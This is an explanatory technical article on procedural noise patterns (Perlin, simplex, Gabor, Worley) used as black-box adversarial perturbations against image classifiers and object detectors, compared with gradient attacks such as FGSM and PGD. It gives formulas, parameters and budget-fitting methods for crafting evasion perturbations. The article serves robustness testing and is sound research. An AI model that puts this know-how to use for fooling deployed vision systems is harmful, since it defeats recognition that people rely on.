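# Procedural noise as adversarial perturbations for image classifiers and object detectors, compared with gradient-based pixel attacks

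## Adversarial perturbations, gradient attacks and how success is measured

Procedural noise consists of image patterns that a program computes from a short formula, a few parameters and a random seed. Graphics programmers invented these patterns to draw natural-looking textures. Since 2018 researchers have also used them to test computer-vision models, by adding a faint pattern to a photograph and checking whether the model still recognises the picture. Used this way, the pattern is an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change to an input chosen to make a model get that input wrong. Gradient-based pixel attacks are the older and better-known way to make adversarial perturbations. They use the slope of the model's error to set the change to each pixel separately.

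Procedural noise and gradient-based attacks are easy to compare incorrectly, because researchers have stated perturbation limits on different scales, and papers by the same group define the universal evasion rate in two different ways.

### What the models output

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and returns a probability for each category on its list. The category with the highest probability is the prediction. Most experiments on procedural noise use ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, each with one correct label out of 1,000. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018), the first work to propose procedural noise as an attack, shows a photograph of a tabby cat that a classifier labelled "tabby" with probability 0.706. With a faint noise pattern added, the classifier gave "shower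 curtain" the highest probability, 0.236, and "tabby" 0.157. The usual metrics count this simply as an error, even though the correct label ranks second.

An object detector returns a list of detections, each with a bounding box (a rectangle around the supposed object), a category and a confidence score. It can therefore fail in more ways than a classifier, by missing an object, mislabeling it, misplacing its box or reporting an object that is not there. The standard measure of a detector's performance, mean average precision (mAP), combines precision and recall over all classes.

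### The perturbation budget and its scales

Many ImageNet classifiers accept images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 150,528 numbers, and an 8-bit file stores each as a whole number from 0 to 255. Write the image as x and the perturbation as δ. The perturbation budget ε is the most that any one of these numbers may change:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The ℓ∞ norm, written ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute value of any entry in δ. With ε = 16, a pixel value of 100 can become anything from 84 to 116, and all 150,528 values can change by that much at once. The budget limits the size of each change but not the pattern the changes form. The result must also be a valid image, so Co and colleagues clipped twice, first the perturbation to the range from −ε to ε and then the sum of image and perturbation to the range from 0 to 255. In a nearly white sky with pixel values of 250, the second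 clipping reduces an increase of 16 to 5.

Software often rescales pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, and papers quote ε on either scale. *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise* (Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2019) allowed a change of 12, written as 12/256, or about 0.047. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2021) used budgets up to 0.0465, and 0.04 when comparing its patterns with other universal perturbations. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), which introduced such perturbations, used 10 on the 0–255 scale, and a later survey, *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023), kept that value. For gradient attacks that must transfer between models, 16/255 was still the standard budget in October 2026,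 when *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it.

| Work | ε as written | On 0–255 | On 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co and colleagues, 2018 | 16 | 16 | 0.0627 |
| Dai and colleagues | 16/255 | 16 | 0.0627 |
| Co and colleagues, 2019 | 12, or 12/256 | 12 | 0.0471 |
| Yan and colleagues, largest budget | 0.0465 | 11.9 | 0.0465 |
| Yan and colleagues, universal comparison | 0.04 | 10.2 | 0.0400 |
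| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues; Weng and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 0.0392 |

The difference between an ε of 10 and 10.2 hardly matters, but going from 12 to 16 raises the limit on each pixel's change by a third, and success rates can rise steeply with ε. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) reports success rates of 5.2% at 4/255, 15.4% at 8/255 and 43.4% at 16/255 for a conventional transfer attack from one network (ResNet-50) to another (DenseNet-121).

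Preprocessing can also make ε values misleading, because some networks convert pixels to a range other than 0–1, and ε must then be converted too. A well-known demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixels. On a 0–1 scale, the same step is 1/255, or about 0.004.

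### What the attacker knows and wants

Adversarial perturbations are evasion attacks, which alter a model's inputs after training. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies these attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients from them. Few real attackers have this access, and according to NIST, the main reason to study this case is to test a system against a worst-case adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs, called queries, and see the outputs. Some systems return confidence scores, while others return only the final label, which makes an effective perturbation harder to find. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) treats the number of queries as a main measure of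 an attack's quality because it determines how long the attack takes.

A tester without access to the target's gradients can also use those of a surrogate, another model that the tester trains or downloads. The tester computes a white-box perturbation for the surrogate and sends the result to the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the tester has full access to the surrogate and none to the target. Perturbations can also transfer between tasks, and *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives the example of transfer from classification to object detection. Most authors classify surrogate attacks as black-box, but Co and colleagues call them grey-box because the attacker needs training data similar to the target's.

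An attack that uses a randomly drawn noise pattern needs no surrogate model or queries. The tester needs queries only to try several patterns and keep whichever works. Co and colleagues used exactly 1,000 queries per image in their main experiment and looked only at the top label of each output. An attack called "black-box" in this literature may therefore use a thousand queries or none.

A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a wrong label chosen in advance, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, which is easier to achieve. Procedural noise attacks are nearly always untargeted.

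### FGSM and PGD

During training, an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the output for image x is far from the correct label y. A gradient attack leaves θ alone and changes x to raise the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. FGSM uses only the sign of each slope and moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. It needs a single backward pass through the network.

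Such a crude step works because images have so many pixel values. Take a linear model whose score is the sum of n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight, and let m be the average absolute value of the weights. Moving every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε·m·n, so the shift grows with the size of the image even when the budget ε stays fixed. With m = 0.001 and ε = 1, the smallest possible change in an 8-bit image, the score for a 224 × 224 colour image shifts by about 150. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur.

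Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps where FGSM takes a single large one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of robustness:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection. After each step, Π moves any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the nearest value within that limit. In practice it also keeps values inside the valid pixel range. Dai and colleagues use ten steps of 1.6/255 under a budget of 16/255, so a value that moves in the same direction every time reaches its limit on the last step. The search can start from a random point inside the budget, and testers often repeat it from several. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that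 the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. Their images came from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and were 28 or 32 pixels on a side, far smaller than ImageNet images.

Both methods treat every pixel value as a separate unknown, 150,528 of them for a 224 × 224 network and 268,203 for one that takes 299 × 299 images. The ℓ∞ limit lets each value change independently, and a backward pass computes the whole gradient at once, so a white-box attacker has no reason to reduce the number of unknowns. Without access to gradients, the naive way to estimate one is to nudge each value up and then down and compare the outputs, which takes two queries per value, as Bhambri and colleagues point out. For a 224 × 224 image, that comes to 301,056 queries for a single gradient. The noise functions of Co and colleagues have four parameters each, which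 makes the search much smaller, but they acknowledge that it can't reach perturbations the functions don't produce.

### Universal perturbations and the arrival of procedural noise

FGSM and PGD compute a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in work published at the CVPR conference in 2017, showed that one fixed pattern can change a network's prediction on most images. They called it a universal perturbation, now often shortened to UAP. Formally it is a vector v that satisfies two conditions:

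‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε and P( f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ) ≥ r

where f(x) is the predicted label, ‖v‖ₚ is the chosen norm (ℓ∞ or the Euclidean ℓ2), the probability runs over natural images, and r is the share of predictions that the attacker wants to change.

Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images one at a time. If the current v already changes the prediction for an image, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise, it finds the smallest extra change that pushes the image, with v already added, over the nearest class boundary, adds that change to v, and projects v back into the budget. It repeats passes over the set until v changes the desired share of predictions. The search for the nearest boundary uses the network's gradients, so the method is white-box. With 10,000 training images and ε = 10, it produced patterns that changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of predictions on the 50,000 ImageNet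 validation images, depending on which of six networks it attacked. The patterns partly transferred between networks, and the one computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of predictions on each of the other five.

Universal perturbations have a visible texture that resembles the procedural noise used in computer graphics. Ken Perlin described his noise function in 1985 as a way to give computer-generated pictures a natural-looking surface, and the film industry adopted it. Co and colleagues noticed the resemblance and hypothesised that procedural noise would also act like a universal perturbation, without the need to train or query a network. They tested Perlin and Gabor noise, and Yan and colleagues later added simplex and Worley noise.

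### Four ways to count an error

Let X be the set of test images, τ(x) the true label of image x, f(x) the model's prediction and s a noise pattern within the budget. Co and colleagues define the universal evasion rate of s as the share of images that the model gets wrong with s added:

universal evasion rate = |{x ∈ X : f(x + s) ≠ τ(x)}| / |X|

For a whole set S of patterns, they define the input-specific evasion rate as the share of images on which at least one pattern causes an error:

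input-specific evasion rate = |{x ∈ X : f(x + s) ≠ τ(x) for some s ∈ S}| / |X|

Papers on universal perturbations normally report the fooling rate, which ignores the true label and counts changed predictions:

fooling rate = |{x ∈ X : f(x + s) ≠ f(x)}| / |X|

The remaining measure, the success rate among correctly classified images, sets aside everything that the model got wrong to begin with:

success rate = |{x ∈ X : f(x) = τ(x) and f(x + s) ≠ τ(x)}| / |{x ∈ X : f(x) = τ(x)}|

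In an invented example of how far these can differ, a model misclassifies 220 of 1,000 images before the noise is added and 600 afterward, including all of the original 220.

| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error before the noise | 220 of 1,000 | 22% |
| Universal evasion rate | 600 of 1,000 | 60% |
| Success among correctly classified images | 380 of 780 | 48.7% |
| Fooling rate | 380 to 600 of 1,000 | 38% to 60% |

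The fooling rate is a range because an image that was already misclassified may switch to another wrong label, which counts as a changed prediction. The success rate also depends on the assumption that the 220 misclassified images stay wrong. If the noise corrected 20 of them, 400 of the 780 correct images must have become wrong to reach the same total, and the success rate would be 51.3%. Calculating both rates exactly requires each image's prediction before and after the noise, not just the two error totals.

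The fooling rate is the share of predictions that a perturbation changes, while the universal evasion rate is the share that differ from the true label. A pattern that does nothing therefore has a fooling rate of zero but a universal evasion rate equal to the model's ordinary error, which was between 20.1% and 29.4% for the five networks that Co and colleagues tested. Their 2019 paper on Gabor noise, however, uses "universal evasion rate" to mean the fooling rate. The two papers by Co and colleagues also used different budgets, 16 and 12, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Yan and colleagues measured success against the true label, and their "robust accuracy" is one minus the universal evasion rate as defined above.

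"Attack success rate", the most common term in current work on gradient attacks, needs the same care. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* defines it as the proportion of inputs misclassified after perturbation, which leaves unclear whether images the model already misclassified count. Dai and colleagues average it over seven target networks and the surrogate, and note that the result is therefore not a pure measure of transfer.

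The input-specific rate can rise but never fall as the tester tries more patterns, so it means little without the number of patterns tried. For example, if two patterns each cause errors on a different half of the images, each has a universal evasion rate of 50%, but the input-specific rate is 100%.

Some papers use other measures. Average sensitivity, in the 2018 paper, reverses the universal rate by taking the share of patterns that cause an error on one image, which identifies fragile images. Universal sensitivity, in the 2019 paper, averages the largest change in any class probability, so it also captures changes that don't alter the label. For targeted attacks, Weng and colleagues count the images pushed into the chosen class, excluding those that already belong to it.

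### Why a test needs random noise beside it

Any perturbation lowers a classifier's accuracy somewhat. To show that a pattern's structure matters, a tester has to compare it with an unstructured pattern that has the same limit, ε, on the change to each pixel value. The standard baseline randomly adds either +ε or −ε to each value, so every value changes by the maximum allowed. Drawing the changes uniformly from between −ε and +ε would make the average change about half as large and the baseline too easy to beat. Salt-and-pepper noise with a probability of 0.1, one of the baselines used by Yan and colleagues, is also weak because it leaves most pixels unchanged.

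A perturbation with random signs does little damage for its size. In the linear model above, it raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, and the expected total is zero. If all the weights are equally large, the typical shift is ε·m·√n, which for a 224 × 224 colour image is 388 times smaller than the shift from FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that such noise often has essentially no effect and can even lower the loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared random vectors with their universal perturbation on the network CaffeNet, both at an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, or roughly five grey levels per value. The random vectors changed 10% of predictions and the universal perturbation changed 85%.

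Co and colleagues tested 10,000 random-sign patterns on Inception v3 at ε = 16. The network's ordinary error was 22.3%, and the patterns' universal evasion rates all fell between 26.0% and 27.9%, so a noise pattern that scored 30% would have been little better than random. The random patterns' input-specific rate was 46.8%, because each image had 10,000 chances to be misclassified. That is a demanding baseline for the procedural noises, which got only 1,000 tries each.

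Researchers have to run the baseline on each model separately, because a model's sensitivity to plain noise does not predict its sensitivity to patterns. In the 2019 experiments, ResNet-50 was more sensitive than VGG-19 to random signs (a median of 25.8% of predictions changed, against 21.0%) but less sensitive to Gabor noise.

### Equal budgets, unequal visibility

The ℓ∞ limit is meant to keep the perturbation from changing what a person would see in the picture, but it does so only roughly. Co and colleagues warn that low-frequency patterns, which have broad, widely spaced bands, are more noticeable than fine ones at the same norm. At normal viewing distance the eye blends neighbouring pixels, so random changes of +16 and −16 largely cancel out, but a band twenty pixels wide at +16 beside another at −16 remains visible as a stripe with a contrast of 32 levels. This matters for any comparison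 with gradient attacks, because procedural noise consists of such broad shapes. Mądry and colleagues had already called for better notions of perceptual similarity, and Panebianco (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, still describes the perturbation norm as an inadequate measure of human perception.

Automatic image-quality scores give some indication of how visible a perturbation is. For the conventional attack mentioned earlier, *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* reports a structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, of 0.86 at 4/255, 0.79 at 8/255 and 0.60 at 16/255. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) compared seven methods at 16/255, and one that smooths its perturbation had the best SSIM and peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). Smoothing tends to shrink the change, which improves PSNR because PSNR depends only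 on the average squared change per pixel, not on how the change is arranged. A good PSNR therefore does not establish that people will overlook a broad pattern, so this result need not contradict the warning about low frequencies.

Comparing attacks at a single ε can reverse their ranking. Dai and colleagues found that at ε = 16/255, the attacks that transfer best look worse than plain PGD, partly because they change many pixel values by the maximum allowed and leave visible speckle. When they varied ε from 2/255 to 32/255 and compared attacks at equal success rates, the stronger attacks generally looked better because they needed a smaller ε to reach the same rate. The same procedure would suit a comparison between procedural noise and pixel attacks, but that comparison should also include human inspection of the images.

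## Generating the noise patterns

A procedural noise generator calculates each pixel's value from its coordinates, without using the image under attack or the model, so a tester can generate a pattern once and add it to every image. The seed fixes the generator's random numbers. A new seed with the same parameters gives a different pattern that looks broadly similar, so anyone repeating a test needs the seed as well as the parameters.

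*Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018), the first draft of the paper that introduced these attacks, divides noise functions into three families. Lattice noise, such as Perlin noise, interpolates between random values or directions at the points of a grid. Sparse convolution noise, such as Gabor noise, adds up copies of one small kernel at random points. Explicit noise consists of images that a program generates in advance and stores. Co and colleagues left it out because stored patterns take up memory and they wanted an attack that uses few computing resources. The memory would hardly matter in most robustness tests, since a thousand grey patterns of 299 × 299 pixels fill about 89 megabytes at one byte per pixel. Yan and colleagues added simplex noise, which also uses a lattice, and Worley noise, which uses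 distances to random points.

### Perlin noise

The simplest lattice noise assigns a random number to every point of a coarse grid and interpolates between these numbers. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (Hoffmann, 2025), a tutorial on training networks for brain scans with synthetic images, calls this value noise and notes that it looks artificial. Perlin noise looks more natural because it assigns each grid point a random direction instead of a number. Graphics programmers call this direction a gradient, but it is unrelated to the gradient of a model's loss. Co and colleagues chose Perlin noise because it is popular and simple, though they acknowledge that other functions may produce a wider variety of patterns.

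Suppose the grid has cells T pixels wide. Dividing a pixel's coordinates by T gives its position (x, y) measured in cells, and the whole-number parts of x and y identify the cell. The program then takes three steps:

1. It looks up the gradients at the cell's four corners. To avoid storing a gradient for every grid point, it computes V[Q[Q[i] + j]] for the corner (i, j), where Q is a shuffled list of whole numbers and V is a list of vectors of length 1.
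2. It takes the dot product of each gradient with the offset from that corner to the pixel. This is zero at the corner itself and grows in the direction of the gradient.
3. It blends the four dot products by bilinear interpolation, first horizontally and then vertically. The weights come from applying a fade polynomial to the fractional parts of x and y:

s(t) = 6t⁵ − 15t⁴ + 10t³

The polynomial rises from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 1, and its first and second derivatives are zero at both ends. The pattern is therefore smooth across cell boundaries, whereas linear weights would leave creases along the grid lines.

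As an example, take a pixel at (0.5, 0.25), halfway across a cell and a quarter of the way along the vertical axis.

| Corner | Gradient | Offset to the pixel | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.25) | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0.5, −0.75) | −0.5 |
| (1, 1) | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.75) | 0.75 |

The horizontal weight is s(0.5) = 0.5, so the two corners at y = 0 average to 0.375 and the two at y = 1 to 0.125. The vertical weight is s(0.25) ≈ 0.1035, and the noise value is

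0.375 + 0.1035 × (0.125 − 0.375) ≈ 0.349

With a linear vertical weight of 0.25 it would have been 0.3125.

In two dimensions, with gradients of length 1, the values range from about −0.71 to 0.71. They reach these extremes at the centre of a cell, when all four gradients point toward it or all four point away. The value is zero at every grid point, whatever the seed, which is one reason the square grid can show through in the pattern.

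### Octaves and the sine colour map

A single layer of Perlin noise consists of soft blobs about the size of a grid cell. To add finer detail, the program adds further layers, called octaves, each with cells half as wide as the layer before. With p for the basic noise function, a and b for the pixel's coordinates, T₁ and T₂ for the horizontal and vertical cell widths and Ω for the number of octaves, the sum is

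q(a, b) = Σₙ p(2ⁿ⁻¹a/T₁, 2ⁿ⁻¹b/T₂), n = 1, …, Ω

Choosing T₁ and T₂ separately allows the pattern to stretch in one direction.

This formula weights every octave equally, whereas Hoffmann describes the normal practice as weighting octaves in inverse proportion to their frequency. Intel's *Source code for anomalib.models.draem.utils.perlin* (2022), part of a library for detecting anomalies in images, has a default "persistence" of 0.5, which halves the amplitude from each octave to the next. With four octaves, the finest layer then has a fifteenth of the total weight, compared with a quarter in the formula above. A tester who uses a library's Perlin function may therefore get a much smoother pattern than the formula describes, and should check the library's default.

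The next step turns the blobs into stripes. Co and colleagues pass the noise value through a sine function, which they call a colour map:

z = sin(2πφq)

Here φ is the sine frequency. The stripes follow the contour lines of q, with one light and one dark band each time q changes by 1/φ. For the example pixel, φ = 1 gives z = sin(2π × 0.349) ≈ 0.812. Multiplying this by a budget of ε = 16 brightens the pixel by about 13 grey levels. With φ = 36, the setting Yan and colleagues used, the same pixel has z ≈ −0.42 and becomes about 7 levels darker.

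The sine frequency φ and the cell width T together determine how wide the bands are. Next to a grid point, a single octave of Perlin noise changes by 1/T per pixel in the direction of the gradient, so one light and one dark band together span T/φ pixels. That is about 27 pixels for T = 160 and φ = 6, but 1.7 for Yan and colleagues' settings of T = 60 and φ = 36. A pixel grid cannot show a wave shorter than two pixels, so where the pattern repeats faster than that, the bands break up into speckle or into false, coarser stripes. The slope varies across the cell, so the same pattern usually contains bands of many widths. Extra octaves steepen the slopes and narrow the bands further.

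### Simplex noise

Yan and colleagues proposed simplex noise as an improvement on Perlin noise. They expected Perlin noise's visible grid directions to weaken the attack, and simplex noise has no noticeable directional artifacts. It uses triangular cells instead of square ones, and sums separate contributions from a triangle's three corners instead of interpolating between a square's four.

The program first has to find the triangle that contains the pixel. It does this by skewing the coordinates so that the triangular grid becomes a square one with each square cut in half along a diagonal. In n dimensions the skew uses the constant

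F = (√(n + 1) − 1)/n

and in two dimensions, where F ≈ 0.366, it moves the point (x, y) to

x′ = x + F(x + y), y′ = y + F(x + y)

The whole parts of x′ and y′ identify the square, and the larger of the two fractional parts determines which half the pixel is in. The program then reverses the skew for each corner of that triangle, to measure real distances, by subtracting G(x′ + y′) from both coordinates, where

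G = (1 − 1/√(n + 1))/n

or about 0.211 in two dimensions. Let Δ be the displacement from a corner to the pixel, d its length and g the corner's random gradient. The corner contributes

max(0, r² − d²)⁴ · (g · Δ)

and the noise value is the sum of the contributions. The first factor is the kernel, which limits each corner's influence to a circle of radius r.

The skew moves the same position as before, (0.5, 0.25), to (0.775, 0.525), which is in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). With the gradients from the Perlin table and r² = 0.5, the three corners contribute 0.0006, 0.0008 and 0.0073, for a total of 0.0087. This is high for simplex noise, because a single corner can contribute at most about 0.0092 with gradients of length 1. The raw output therefore needs rescaling, usually to the range from −1 to 1, before it can fill a perturbation budget.

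According to Yan and colleagues, programmers usually set r² to 0.5 or 0.6. In two dimensions, 0.5 is exactly the square of the triangle's height, so a corner's influence fades to zero at the opposite side. At 0.6, the influence extends slightly past that side and is cut off abruptly, but the jump is far too small to see.

Simplex noise also takes less computation than Perlin noise in high dimensions. A Perlin cell in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, each needing a dot product with n multiplications, so computing one value takes O(n·2ⁿ) operations. A simplex, the n-dimensional version of a triangle, has only n + 1 corners, and computing one value takes O(n²) operations. The saving is slight in two dimensions, where a simplex has three corners instead of four, but larger in four dimensions, where it has five instead of sixteen. Yan and colleagues tested noise in two, three and four dimensions.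 A program can make an image from three- or four-dimensional noise by holding the extra coordinates fixed and computing a flat slice. The slice looks much like ordinary two-dimensional noise, but its blobs vary more because it cuts through some near their centres and others near their edges.

The set of possible random gradients also depends on the dimension. In two dimensions, Yan and colleagues recommend 8 or 16 directions evenly spaced around a circle. In three, they use the directions from the centre of a cube to the midpoints of its 12 edges, and in four, the equivalent 32 directions in a hypercube.

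Their simplex algorithm has one main parameter, the step S, which divides the pixel coordinates as T does in Perlin noise. They set it to 40 for ImageNet photographs, which makes the sides of the triangles about 33 pixels long. The algorithm has no sine colour map, so it produces broad, soft blobs, whereas their Perlin noise has fine stripes. Any difference in their results for the two noises could therefore come from the stripes rather than the shape of the grid. Separating the two effects would require testing both noises with and without the sine map.

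### Gabor noise

Gabor noise is made from many copies of a small striped patch, the Gabor kernel. The kernel is a cosine wave multiplied by a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve that fades the stripes out with distance from the centre. With s for the Gaussian's standard deviation in pixels, T for the period of the wave in pixels and ω for its orientation, the kernel is

g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/(2s²)) · cos((2π/T)(x cos ω + y sin ω))

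Suppose that s = 8, T = 8 and ω = 0. The kernel is 1 at its centre, −0.88 four pixels to the right, where the cosine is at its lowest, and 0.61 eight pixels to the right. It is also 0.61 eight pixels above the centre, because the cosine varies only horizontally when ω = 0. The stripes run at right angles to the direction ω.

To fill an image, the program draws random points (xᵢ, yᵢ), centres a copy of the kernel on each and adds the copies up with weights wᵢ:

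q(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ g(x − xᵢ, y − yᵢ)

This noise is the convolution of the kernel with an image that is zero everywhere except at the random points, which is why it is called sparse convolution noise. Co and colleagues chose it because a few parameters control its frequencies more precisely than is possible with other procedural noises. The kernel also resembles filters that image networks learn in their first layers.

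In the 2018 draft, the program placed 32, 64 or 96 points, drawing their weights from between −1 and 1 and their coordinates from the whole numbers 0 to 23. Taken literally, that range would put every point in one corner of a 299 × 299 image. The coordinates are presumably positions within a cell, since programs for Gabor noise commonly divide the image into square cells and draw points within each. In the study devoted to Gabor noise, Co and colleagues gave every kernel the same weight and a width of 23 pixels. They made the number of points proportional to the size of the image so that the kernels would cover all of it.

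If all the kernels share one orientation, the stripes run in the same direction across the whole image and the noise is anisotropic. Isotropic noise mixes orientations so that no direction stands out, and it looks more like a tangle of short curved bands. The 2019 study used only anisotropic noise to keep the analysis simple. The final version of the 2018 paper added a fourth parameter, isotropy (ξ), to the width, period and orientation.

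The sum of the kernels has uneven contrast because the stripes of neighbouring kernels reinforce each other where they line up and cancel where they are out of step, leaving faint areas. In 2019, Co and colleagues corrected this with an algorithm by the graphics researchers Fabrice Neyret and Eric Heitz that normalises the noise's "variance spectrum", so that the pattern swings between its minimum and maximum throughout. The idea is to divide the noise by the contrast around each pixel. One way to estimate that contrast is to subtract the mean from the noise, square the result, blur it over an area wider than a stripe to get the local variance, and take the square root. Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents the division from magnifying areas with almost no pattern.

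Variance normalisation affects how much of the budget the pattern uses. If the stripes range from −0.8 to 0.8 in one part of the image and from −0.2 to 0.2 in another, scaling the whole pattern to fit ε = 16 changes pixels by up to 16 grey levels in the first part but only up to 4 in the second. After variance normalisation, both can reach 16. The 2018 draft instead passed Gabor noise through the sine colour map, with its own sine frequency as a fifth parameter.

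### A trap in the Gabor notation

The papers by Co and colleagues write the kernel in three different ways, and copying a parameter value from one formula into another can ruin the pattern. The 2018 draft uses a frequency ν, in cycles per pixel, and an inverse width α. The final version of the same paper uses λ, which is a period. The 2019 study also uses λ, but its formula multiplies by λ instead of dividing, which makes it a frequency:

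g(x, y) = κ · exp(−πσ²(x² + y²)) · cos(2πλ(x cos ω + y sin ω))

A larger σ makes the Gaussian in this formula narrower, although the accompanying text calls σ its width. If s is the standard deviation, then σ = 1/(s√(2π)), or about 0.4/s.

In the 2019 study, σ and λ both ranged from 1.5 to 9, but these values make no sense in the printed formula. With σ = 1.5, the kernel drops to less than a thousandth of its peak height one pixel from the centre, so the pattern would consist of isolated dots. With λ = 2, there would be two waves per pixel, and for ω = 0 or π/2 the cosine would equal 1 at every pixel, leaving no stripes. The paper also says that λ corresponds to the thickness of the bands, which is true of a period but not of a frequency. The program probably treated λ as a period and σ as a width, both in pixels, as in the formula with s and T above. Yan and colleagues' settings for Gabor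 noise, σ = 8 and λ = 8, also make sense only if the parameters are interpreted this way.

Other letters change meaning too. The 2019 study uses κ first for the height of the Gaussian and then for the kernel's size of 23 pixels. In the 2018 papers, ω is both the orientation of Gabor noise and the number of octaves of Perlin noise. Plotting one kernel before generating a thousand patterns is a quick way to catch a mistake.

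### Worley noise

Worley noise has the shortest recipe. The program places N random points in the image, and each pixel's value is the distance to the nearest one:

q(p) = minᵢ ‖p − pᵢ‖

The value is zero at each point and increases with distance until the pixel is equally far from two points, where it begins to fall again. This creates ridges that divide the image into irregular cells with dark centres and bright borders, like cobblestones.

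The number of points, N, is the only parameter besides the seed. Yan and colleagues used 50 and 100 points. In a 224 × 224 image, the average distance from a pixel to the nearest point is about 16 pixels with 50 points and 11 with 100, ignoring the edges of the image. This distance is inversely proportional to the square root of N, as is the width of the cells, so halving the width takes four times as many points. They used the same numbers of points for CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels on a side, so each cell covers fewer pixels but the same share of the image.

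Their algorithm divides each distance by a constant to bring it into a fixed range and draws the result as a shade of grey. It then colours the N random points red. A hundred red pixels are about 0.2% of a 224 × 224 image, but about 10% of a CIFAR-10 image. In the CIFAR-10 image, the red pixels could well contribute to the effect alongside the cellular noise.

Distances are never negative, so a tester should also subtract the midpoint of their range before applying the budget. Otherwise the pattern can only brighten the photograph, so it would use half of the permitted range from −ε to ε, and part of its effect would be a general rise in brightness.

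### Fitting a pattern to the budget

The generators produce numbers on scales of their own, and the tester has to convert them into pixel changes of at most ε. For a pattern z with values from −1 to 1, the usual methods all fit one formula:

δ = clip(k·z, −ε, ε)

where clip replaces any value outside the limits with the nearest limit. Setting k = ε scales the pattern so that only its peaks reach the limit. A larger k pushes more pixels to the limit and flattens the tops of the waves. As k grows, the result approaches ε times the sign of z, a pattern with only two values.

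Co and colleagues describe their patterns as clipped, but this doesn't specify k, the factor that multiplies the sine map's output before clipping. The 2018 draft puts pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 and clips the output, which runs from −1 to 1, at ε = 16/256 = 0.0625, which corresponds to k = 255 on the 0–255 scale. If the phases of the sine are evenly spread, about 96% of pixels end up exactly at the limit, and the result hardly differs from taking the sign. If a tester instead clips the same output at 16 on the 0–255 scale without multiplying it first, no pixel changes by more than one grey level, so the perturbation is practically invisible to people and has almost no effect on models.

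| Method, with ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale | Example pixel (z = 0.812) | Average change, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling (k = 16) | 13 | 10.2 |
| Clipping as in the 2018 draft (k = 255) | 16 | 15.7 |
| Taking the sign | 16 | 16 |

All three patterns satisfy the same ℓ∞ limit, but taking the sign produces twice the mean squared change that scaling does. This affects comparisons with the random-noise baseline, in which every value is +ε or −ε. A scaled pattern has half the baseline's mean squared change, whereas a clipped or sign pattern has nearly the same. Taking the sign also turns the smooth waves into bands with hard edges, so switching between scaling and taking the sign changes the pattern's shape as well as its strength.

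### Spreading the pattern over the colour channels

The generators compute one number per pixel, but a colour image has three. Co and colleagues used a greyscale colour map, which applies the same change to red, green and blue, so the pattern makes pixels lighter or darker but mostly preserves their hue. They chose greyscale to limit the number of parameters. Other colour maps could produce a wider range of perturbations, but the researchers warned that each pattern might then fool a model on fewer images.

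The random baseline in the 2019 study draws a separate sign for each of the three colour channels, which produces coloured speckle. A grey noise pattern therefore differs from the baseline in colour as well as in structure. A tester can separate the effects of colour and structure by adding a second baseline that draws one random sign per pixel and copies it to all three channels.

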